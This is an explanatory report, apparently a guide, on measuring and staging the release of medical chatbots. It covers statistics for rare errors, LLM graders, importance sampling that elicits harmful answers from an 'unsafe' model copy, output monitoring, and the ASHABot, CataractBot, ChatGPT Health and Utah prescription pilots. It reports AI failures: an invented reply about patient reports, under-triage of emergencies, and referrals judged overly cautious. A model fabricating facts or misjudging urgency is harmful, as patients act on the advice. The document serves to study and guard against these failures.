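| 200 answers reviewed | Perfect reviewers | Sensitivity 0.35 |
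|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all questions | 18% | 7% |
| Danger signs only | 98% | 75% |

Meletis and colleagues describe the same approach in animal health as risk-based sampling. It depends on knowing where the risk is. If the chatbot also gives dangerous advice about a skin cream, a sample of answers about danger signs can't reveal it. Finding no errors in 200 answers about danger signs limits the error rate for those questions to 1.5%. Since they make up 5% of all questions, they add at most 0.075 percentage points to the overall error rate. This sets no limit on errors in the other 95%, so the team still needs to review answers to some ordinary questions.

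### Screening by software before clinicians read

Doctors are also more likely to find severe errors if an LLM grader first picks out suspicious answers for them to review. Suppose the grader reads 10,000 answers, ten of which contain severe errors. If it flags 80% of the severe errors and 5% of the other answers, doctors receive about 508 answers, eight of which contain severe errors. Severe errors are then about 16 times as common among the flagged answers as in the full set.

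The chance of catching at least one severe error is 1 − (1 − *rgs*)ᴺ, where *g* is the grader's sensitivity and *N* is the number of answers the grader reads. With doctors' sensitivity at 0.35, the chance is 94%. If the same doctors read 508 answers chosen at random, it would be 16%.

This works only if the grader can recognise the errors that matter, including omissions, which graders often miss. The 80% sensitivity figure must come from testing the grader on known severe errors, not from its general agreement with clinicians. The team also needs 10,000 realistic questions, and if it makes them by rewording 200 real ones, the answers will be heavily clustered.

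Screening is also better at finding errors than at showing that few remain. In this example, the grader passes almost 9,500 answers. If doctors read 300 of these at random and find nothing wrong, the upper limit on the rate of severe errors in the rest is still 1%, or about 95 answers, even if the doctors never miss an error.

### Making rare errors appear more often

Researchers can also make a model produce its rare failures more often and then correct for the increase, a method statisticians call importance sampling. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal calculations to create an "unsafe" copy that gives harmful answers more readily. They then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. For example, if 100 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and the original was 200 times less likely to write each of them, the original's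 estimated rate of harmful answers is 100 × (1/200) / 500, or 0.1%.

In tests, the method matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Such methods are needed because asking each question only once can miss rare harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

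The method requires access to the model's internal weights, which builders don't have if they rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also relies on an LLM grader to recognise harmful answers, and it estimates the risk for only one fixed question at a time. An unsafe copy of the model would not reveal faults in a health chatbot's speech recognition or search, which can fail before the language model receives anything.

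*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the unsafe copy. It repeatedly checks unfinished answers and uses more computation on those that seem to be heading towards a failure, but it too relies on the model's internal signals. These techniques are still new. *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark published in November 2026, compares ways of training a model to produce realistic examples of its own rare failures. No earlier training method beat the simple approach of collecting real failures by ordinary sampling and training the model on them. That approach helps little if a team hasn't yet found a failure.

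### Using prior evidence

A team usually has some idea of the error rate before it starts, perhaps from testing an earlier version or from knowing how similar chatbots perform. Bayesian statistics combines this prior evidence with the new results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the prior evidence can matter, using an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In the example, a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes serious reactions in 15 of 10,000 patients, while a new agent has caused none in its first 167.

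The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, 12 times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead start with the belief that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one and almost certainly no more than five times as risky. After the 167 patients, their upper limit is 0.11%. They also show that the result depends strongly on the starting belief, even when that belief is meant to be neutral.

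Suppose the team's prior evidence is equivalent to one severe error in 1,000 answers, and perfect reviewers then find none in 200 new ones. The estimated rate falls from 1/1,000 to 1/1,200, or 0.083%, and the upper limit is 0.25% instead of the 1.5% that the rule of three gives for the 200 answers alone. Almost all of that improvement comes from the earlier 1,000 answers. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the new chatbot resembles the old one, which is doubtful after a change of model or language. The team should publish its starting belief and show how the results change with a more pessimistic one.

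Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit as if it were the best estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's supposedly cautious upper limit for the false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using the average Bayesian estimate. Staff could likewise take a chatbot's emergency alerts less seriously if someone quotes them the highest plausible false-alarm rate.

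### Forecasting from a small test

A test that finds no failures may still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues use these to predict what will happen when a model is asked many more questions (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). They estimate the probability that the model will give a bad answer to each test question. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest tend to rise in a regular way as the number of questions increases.

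Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 questions and 1.78 for 100,000, which means the riskiest of 100,000 questions would have a 1.7% chance of a bad answer. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest questions in the test.

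The method was tested mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When 900 questions were used to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem, but too rough to tell whether a chatbot will make five severe errors or fifty. The forecasts depend on just ten questions and assume that test questions and real ones come from the same source.

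Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and found the forecasts reliable for the other 70%. But they divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request would have ended up in both groups. This makes the result weaker evidence about new topics.

A health team would also have to ask each question many times to estimate how likely it is to produce an error. In their most realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions. Only software could grade that many answers, so the team's forecast would leave out any errors the software failed to detect.

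In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used LLM graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of deliberately difficult prompts. That comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour for which both tests existed.

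However, for the one model whose rates the researchers predicted before looking at the results, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming the rates would not change. Its worst prediction for that model was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main reason was that the test software differed from the software in actual use. A health team should therefore send its test questions through the same messaging service, speech recognition and search program that its users will have.

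Williams and colleagues add that replaying a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Health teams have far fewer conversations to replay. If a team replayed 781 logged questions, the number Jha and colleagues had, and a perfect grader found no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate would still be about 0.4%, or about 190 severe errors in 50,000 answers.

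## What changes with real users, and how staged release responds

Unlike test users in a pilot, real users may have an operation booked or a sick baby at home, and they face consequences if they follow a wrong answer. Published records of ASHABot and CataractBot in field use describe several problems that a pilot would have been very unlikely to reveal.

### ASHABot's first 107 days

Twenty ASHAs sent the chatbot 1,761 messages between May and August 2024, and it classed 1,612 of them as clinical questions. It answered 264 of these (16.4%) with "I don't know", compared with 20.1% in the pilot with field workers. The lower rate is weak evidence that the chatbot had improved, because 1,040 of the 1,761 messages were taps on follow-up questions it had suggested, which probably stay closer to the documents than users' own questions do.

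Voice messages remained a problem. Ramjee and colleagues report that 101 of the 264 questions the chatbot passed on to the supervisors (ANMs) were voice messages (38.3%). The ASHAs sent 470 voice messages, so the chatbot failed to answer about 21% of them, compared with 13% of tapped and typed messages (163 of 1,291). The program transcribed BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, as "BCC", and one ANM ignored the question because she assumed "BCC" was a vaccine she didn't know. It also transcribed *vajan* (weight) as *bhajan* (devotional song), but ANMs answered that question correctly after listening to the recording.

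Some ASHAs who saw the faulty transcripts stopped asking important questions by voice. One preferred to ask her ANM which vaccine to use, because she feared that a misunderstanding could lead her to give the wrong one. This caution was sensible, but it means the logs understate how often the chatbot would have mistranscribed the most important questions.

The human fallback mostly failed. The chatbot sent the 15 ANMs 6,915 requests to answer a question, and they accepted 1,491. It needed three relevant replies to form an agreed answer but received 2.28 on average, so it produced agreed answers to only 19 questions. These took an average of 59 hours to arrive, and by then the ASHA had usually asked someone else. In the pilot, Khushi Baby staff and the research team had stood in for the ANMs, and they had good reason to reply. The real ANMs told interviewers they gained nothing from the extra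 work, and some feared that a wrong answer would embarrass them.

The first users also received unusual support, since a field worker phoned them regularly throughout. Ho and Jain report in *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop* that ASHABot has since grown to more than 11,000 ASHAs and 50,000 questions. That is between four and five questions per worker, whereas the first 20 users averaged 88 messages each, and one sent 555. The first group's questions may therefore be a poor guide to what later users asked. Ho and Jain give no error rate for the larger group.

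### Why "helpful" votes do not measure accuracy

ASHABot attached a poll to 20% of its answers, asking whether the answer was helpful, and 95.7% of the votes were "yes". Ramjee and colleagues do not publish the number of votes, and 22 "yes" votes out of 23 would give the same percentage. But even thousands of votes would mainly measure the ASHAs' satisfaction.

One ASHA said that during a chaotic vaccination session she had swapped the vaccines for two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months. She recalled the chatbot telling her that she could give the missed vaccine the following month. She was relieved, and said she would otherwise have kept going back to the children's homes to check on them.

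The advice may well have been right, though Ramjee and colleagues report no doctor's opinion of it. She asked because she didn't know the answer, so she would probably have voted "helpful" whether or not it was right. The reply also ended home visits that might have revealed a problem, and a reviewer who reads only the text can easily overlook that effect.

Users can also reject a correct answer. The ASHA who sent 555 messages believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food. The chatbot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach, and her ANM sided with her. Ramjee and colleagues consider the chatbot's answer correct, so a "no" vote from her would have counted against a good answer.

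As the ASHAs came to trust the chatbot, they checked its answers less often. Many said they would believe it over their ANM, partly because its welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner. One said that "whatever the government says is correct". The training had encouraged all of them to report inaccuracies, but of the 18 ASHAs interviewed, only the most active one reported an answer that conflicted with what she knew.

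To find out whether the pilot's accuracy held up, clinicians would have to rate a random sample of field answers on the same form as before. Ramjee and colleagues report no such ratings for the 107 days.

### CataractBot's 24 weeks in a hospital

CataractBot provides better evidence on accuracy, because hospital staff were supposed to check every answer. In the 24 weeks covered by *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, 318 patients and attendants (mostly relatives) sent 1,992 messages. Another 232 people signed up but never sent a message. Of the messages, 1,797 were medical or logistical questions, and the staff verified 91.71% of the answers.

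The study's two figures for wrong answers, 17.75% and 18.06%, have different denominators. Experts rejected 319 of the 1,797 answers, or 17.75%. They wrote corrections for 301 of the 319, or about 18.06% of the 1,666 answers that received a verdict. In the other 18 cases, the patient learned that the answer was wrong but never received a correction.

Experts rejected 319 answers, of which 145 were "I don't know" replies. The other 174 were about 11% of the actual answers the chatbot gave. Most corrections to medical answers added information, while 7.8% changed a fact, often because the doctor had a different preference. For example, the chatbot told a patient to continue a normal diet after surgery, but a doctor advised against oily food.

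Experts marked 65.60% of answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four. Part of this gain is surely real, because the doctors' corrections went into the knowledge base and the share of "I don't know" replies fell by almost eight percentage points. But the experts may also have begun to read answers less carefully before approving them, and the answers increasingly repeated the experts' own corrections. Outside reviewers could have separated these effects by rating early and late answers mixed together, without being told which were which.

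Ramjee and colleagues report that the surgeons see around 50 patients and perform about ten operations a day. Experts took an average of 160 minutes to verify an answer, and the patient had only the unverified version until then.

Many questions concerned the patient's own case, such as when the surgery would be or what blood sugar level to maintain. To protect privacy, the builders hadn't given the chatbot access to medical records. On the day before surgery, patients and relatives sent 38% of all logistical questions, often asking the same thing several times. The experts left a quarter of logistical answers unverified, compared with 1.26% of medical ones. When a coordinator asked for a patient's record number, the chatbot couldn't connect the reply with the original question and answered "I don't know" again.

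Test users are unlikely to ask such questions because they have no surgery date. Builders can give each test user an invented patient file with a surgery date, a diagnosis and recent test results, and ask them to write as that patient would.

One patient sent the single word "Reports?", and the chatbot replied, "Your test reports have already been shared with the surgical team". It had no way of knowing this. A researcher who read the logs found five invented replies, or 0.25% of all messages. A doctor in a pilot might well have approved this one, since it sounds plausible and contains no false medical statement. But a patient who still had the reports at home could have concluded they didn't need to bring them.

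The doctors' corrections also created contradictions. One doctor approved advice that patients could wash their hair 10 days after surgery. Another changed it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon in charge of the knowledge base added that version too. The chatbot then told some patients 10 days, some two weeks and some 10 to 14 days, while each doctor kept correcting it to their own preference. The researchers propose storing each doctor's advice in a separate part of the knowledge base. That would suit a hospital where every patient has one surgeon, but a national service would have to settle on one answer.

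The senior surgeon approved 205 additions in 24 weeks, so within a few months the chatbot was answering from a knowledge base considerably different from the one its builders had tested.

### What people do with a correct answer

Neither field study measured whether users understood the answers and acted on them correctly. Bean and colleagues measured this in an experiment with acted-out medical scenarios. They randomly assigned participants to use either a language model or, as a control, any source they would normally use at home. Each participant had to name the likely conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

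| Measure | Relevant condition named | Right level of care chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the same models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

Participants without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care. A hospital that tested only the models would have expected the models to help.

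Participants' incomplete descriptions explain only some of the loss. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. A reviewer who sees the right condition in a list of three may accept the answer, even if the user then chooses one of the other two.

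The participants were playing a role, whereas people who are ill may read more carefully or panic. A chatbot that gives one clear instruction, such as "go to a hospital now", also leaves less room for misunderstanding than one that lists possible diagnoses. Builders can test how well people understand an answer cheaply in a pilot, by asking people like the intended users to read it and explain what they would do next. If clinicians rate an answer correct but a third of readers would stay at home when they need a hospital, the team should rewrite it.

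### ChatGPT Health after 600,000 physician comments

OpenAI had far more physician review than a hospital or charity could afford. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians gave feedback on model answers over 600,000 times in two years. The company opened the service to a small group of early users in January 2026, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* later reported its general release. The physicians reviewed a general model rather than a chatbot with a curated knowledge base, but the case can still help in judging how much extensive review improves safety.

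An independent test followed in February. Researchers wrote 60 medical cases and presented each in 16 versions, some of which included a barrier to getting care or a person playing down the symptoms, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In more than half of the replies about emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than physicians thought necessary. In one asthma case, it recognised early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. It also recommended overly urgent care in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

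Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 51.6% figure for emergencies comes from 33 of 64 replies about just four cases. The cases were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without test results. Without the added pressures, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency once in these four cases. The figure therefore can't be read as the share of all emergencies that the chatbot would miss.

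The test also required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how these constraints affected other models. In an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to give a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could answer freely. With the four original emergencies, however, six models recommended too little urgency more often in free-text replies (50%) than in replies to the original prompt (17%).

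All of those free-text failures recommended same-day care, which the graders classified as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Whether that is a severe error depends on how fast the patient is getting worse. A pilot's rating form should therefore distinguish "now" from "today", and reviewers should judge the full reply rather than a category derived from it.

The original test is good evidence that dangerous faults remained even after 600,000 physician comments, and that outsiders could find them within weeks. It does not reliably show how often users encounter these faults, because the researchers wrote the cases and no patients took part. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

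OpenAI also uses automated monitors to check health responses in live use for possible factual problems. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the share of responses flagged had fallen by 71% in two months. Despite the physician review, earlier versions had therefore been flagged more than three times as often. OpenAI does not publish the rate, so readers can't tell how many flagged responses remain. A monitor for factual problems may also miss an answer that is accurate but omits the advice to go to hospital.

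### The steps of a staged release

A staged release lets the team collect evidence from real use while people still check much of what the system does. The team moves to the next stage only if the results are good enough.

The first step can be a hidden trial, in which the chatbot receives real messages but no patient sees its answers. Clinicians reply as usual and later compare their replies with the chatbot's. In *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, Gleason, Kidu and colleagues describe a closely related method at Johns Hopkins University. They built a system separate from the hospital's live records and ran a language model on 6,941 stored messages from 497 patient accounts. They tested whether the system worked but did not measure the accuracy of its output.

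Real messages are better test material than invented ones, but clinicians who tried the Johns Hopkins system wanted more information about the patients to judge the output. Real messages also make privacy harder to protect. In a check, the program that removed names and other identifiers found 95.1% of them, so the team continued to treat every message as confidential.

When a chatbot runs hidden from users, nobody replies to its follow-up questions or acts on its advice, so the faults that Bean and colleagues found would not appear. A new WhatsApp service also has no existing stream of messages to test on, so its builders could have nurses answer the first few hundred questions while the chatbot runs unseen alongside them.

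In the next step, a clinician approves every answer before the user receives it. This is the only step in which review can stop a wrong answer to a real user before it does harm, provided the clinician reads carefully. CataractBot is less strict, because patients see the unverified answer immediately. In the following step of the release, clinicians review every answer after it is sent, and in the last step they review only a sample.

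Reviewing answers after patients receive them is safe only if there is still time to undo any harm. A doctor can usually correct a wrong acne cream the next morning, but by then a woman with a severe headache and blurred vision may have had a seizure. A chatbot can therefore be at different stages of release for different topics. Its builders might audit a sample of answers about diet while sending every possible emergency to an approved template and a nurse on call.

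### What zero errors would show in Utah

The US state of Utah is using staged review for software that prescribes medicines. These systems make narrower decisions than a chatbot that accepts any question, but their rules are unusually explicit. Bruce (October 2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health could issue initial prescriptions for acne with three stages of physician review. Its system can choose only among preapproved treatments applied to the skin, based on photographs and structured answers.

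In the first stage of a Utah pilot, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. In the third, physicians review a weekly sample. The table is based on the assumptions that the 500 patients include the first 100, leaving 400 for the second stage, and that the system makes one decision per patient. The weekly sample size of 20 is invented.

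If physicians find no severe errors, the upper 95% limits on the severe error rate are:

| Decisions reviewed | Perfect reviewers | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 3% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| Next 400 patients | 0.75% | 0.94% | 2.1% |
| Both stages together (500) | 0.6% | 0.75% | 1.7% |
| One weekly sample of 20 | 14% | 17% | 40% |
| 25 weekly samples (500) | 0.6% | 0.75% | 1.7% |

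Even with perfect reviewers, a first stage that finds no severe errors would therefore be compatible with a severe error in one of every 33 prescriptions. Such a stage can detect a system that is badly wrong, which is a reasonable aim, but it can't show that severe errors are rare. The combined figures apply only if the company changes nothing between stages.

The early stages of release also include few patients from rare groups. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 2% of patients were pregnant, the first 500 would include about ten, and even if the chatbot made the correct decision for all ten, the upper limit on its error rate for pregnant patients would be 26%. The company could reduce this uncertainty by testing the chatbot on invented cases of pregnant patients before release.

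Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use. A physician who reviews 100 prescriptions might therefore reject three or four, so zero disagreements would be surprising. Many disagreements may be about which of two suitable creams is better. The company and the state need to separate these from severe errors before deciding what counts as a pass.

Another Utah agreement, covering Legion Health's system for renewing stable patients' psychiatric medicines, sets pass marks in advance. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician must review each of the first 250 requests before renewal, and the rate of agreement with the system must exceed 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after renewal, and the rate must exceed 99%. After that, they check random samples every month.

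The first rule allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases. A system with which physicians disagree 4% of the time would have only a 3% chance of passing. The chance would be 44% at a disagreement rate of 2%, which is slightly too high, and 89% at a rate of 1%. The rule is good at stopping a clearly inadequate system, but it treats all disagreements alike, and one of the four permitted could be a dangerous renewal. A better rule would add a separate limit for severe errors, with a pause after the first one.

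### The first published results

Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for 191 common medicines, has published results from its first five months in Utah. Its physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

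The second figure can only be higher than the first, because nobody rechecked the 91% that the first physician had approved. Doctors who catch one in three errors, or even four in five, will have approved some renewals they should have stopped. A fair second review would mix a random sample of the approved cases with the disputed ones. The figures also come from the company's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

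The system declined to renew the prescription in 28% of cases. Physicians called 31% of its referrals to a clinician overly cautious, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more. That may be right, but the 91% figure would no longer apply to the adjusted version, which could approve some dangerous renewals that the current version rightly refuses.

Accounts of the second phase differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. If perfect reviewers found no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate would be 0.3% after checking all 1,000 cases, but 3% after checking only 100.

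### Which rules apply

Utah's agreements are exceptions to state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can change how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the field. Legion Health must also report monthly on complaints, adverse outcomes and agreement with physicians.

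A state cannot waive federal law. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises questions about whether the system is a medical device and whether it needed review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the pilot began. Under US law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended use. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Builders of an information chatbot should determine whether it is a medical device before anyone uses it in the field, since a good pilot result does not replace any approval they may need.

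Local doctors can object even if the state approves. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board had called for an immediate suspension and said it had learned of the programme only after launch. The state kept the pilot running and later formed a working group with the board.

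The consumer organisation Public Citizen objects to the staged design, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" (Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026)). That fairly describes the last stage, but continuous review is not necessarily safer if a tired physician approves hundreds of decisions a day. Reviewing a smaller sample with planted errors would at least show how many mistakes the physician notices.

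### Audits and incident reports

The strength of a sampled audit depends on how many answers the reviewers read and how many errors they notice. If they read a share *f* of the answers and notice a share *s* of severe errors, they catch each severe error with probability *fs*. The number of severe errors that must occur before there is an even chance of catching the first is

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *fs*).

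If an audit samples 5% of conversations and reviewers recognize 35% of the severe errors they see, about 39 severe errors must occur before the audit has an even chance of catching at least one. With perfect reviewers, it would still take about 14. The error rate doesn't change these numbers, only how long the errors take to accumulate, which ranges from days if the rate is high to possibly years if it is low.

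Random audits are best at detecting a sudden breakdown. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers a week, reviewers read a random 50 and recognize 35% of the severe errors in them, and a faulty update raises the severe error rate to 2%. The reviewers have an even chance of catching at least one severe error within two weeks. If the rate rises only to 0.2%, they need about 20 weeks for the same chance. To do better on emergencies, reviewers should read every conversation that mentions a danger sign and sample randomly from the rest.

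Incident reports can reveal errors that reviewers would not recognise from the text, such as CataractBot's reply about test reports. But ASHABot's users noticed few problems, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a chatbot is making few errors. If people report one in 20 severe errors, there is a 77% chance that none will be reported in a month with five severe errors.

The team should look for incidents instead of waiting for complaints. It could phone a random sample of users who described a danger sign and ask what they did next. It could also ask nearby clinics to report patients who arrived late because of the chatbot's advice, and search the logs for people who asked the same question several times. When an incident is confirmed, one person should be responsible for deciding that day whether to block the topic or switch off the chatbot.

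### Going back a stage after a change

Staged release is usually based on the assumption that confidence grows as more answers are reviewed. When the model changes, much of the evidence from those reviews no longer applies. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, so a chatbot built on a vendor's model could have that model replaced several times during a year-long pilot like Nolla's.

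Before switching models, the team can rerun the questions from the pilot and run the new model on live messages without showing users its answers, while the old model continues to serve them. Clinicians then compare the answers that differ in their essential advice. If the new model passes, the team should return to approving answers in advance for a fixed number of conversations and restart the count of reviewed answers.

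Adding a document calls for a smaller test, in which the team can rerun the questions whose retrieved passages have changed and all the emergency questions, because a new page on headaches could push the page on danger signs out of the search results. At CataractBot's pace of more than eight additions a week, testing each one separately would be tedious. Testing them in a weekly batch would be manageable, and it would let one clinician spot conflicting advice, such as two doctors approving different instructions about washing hair.
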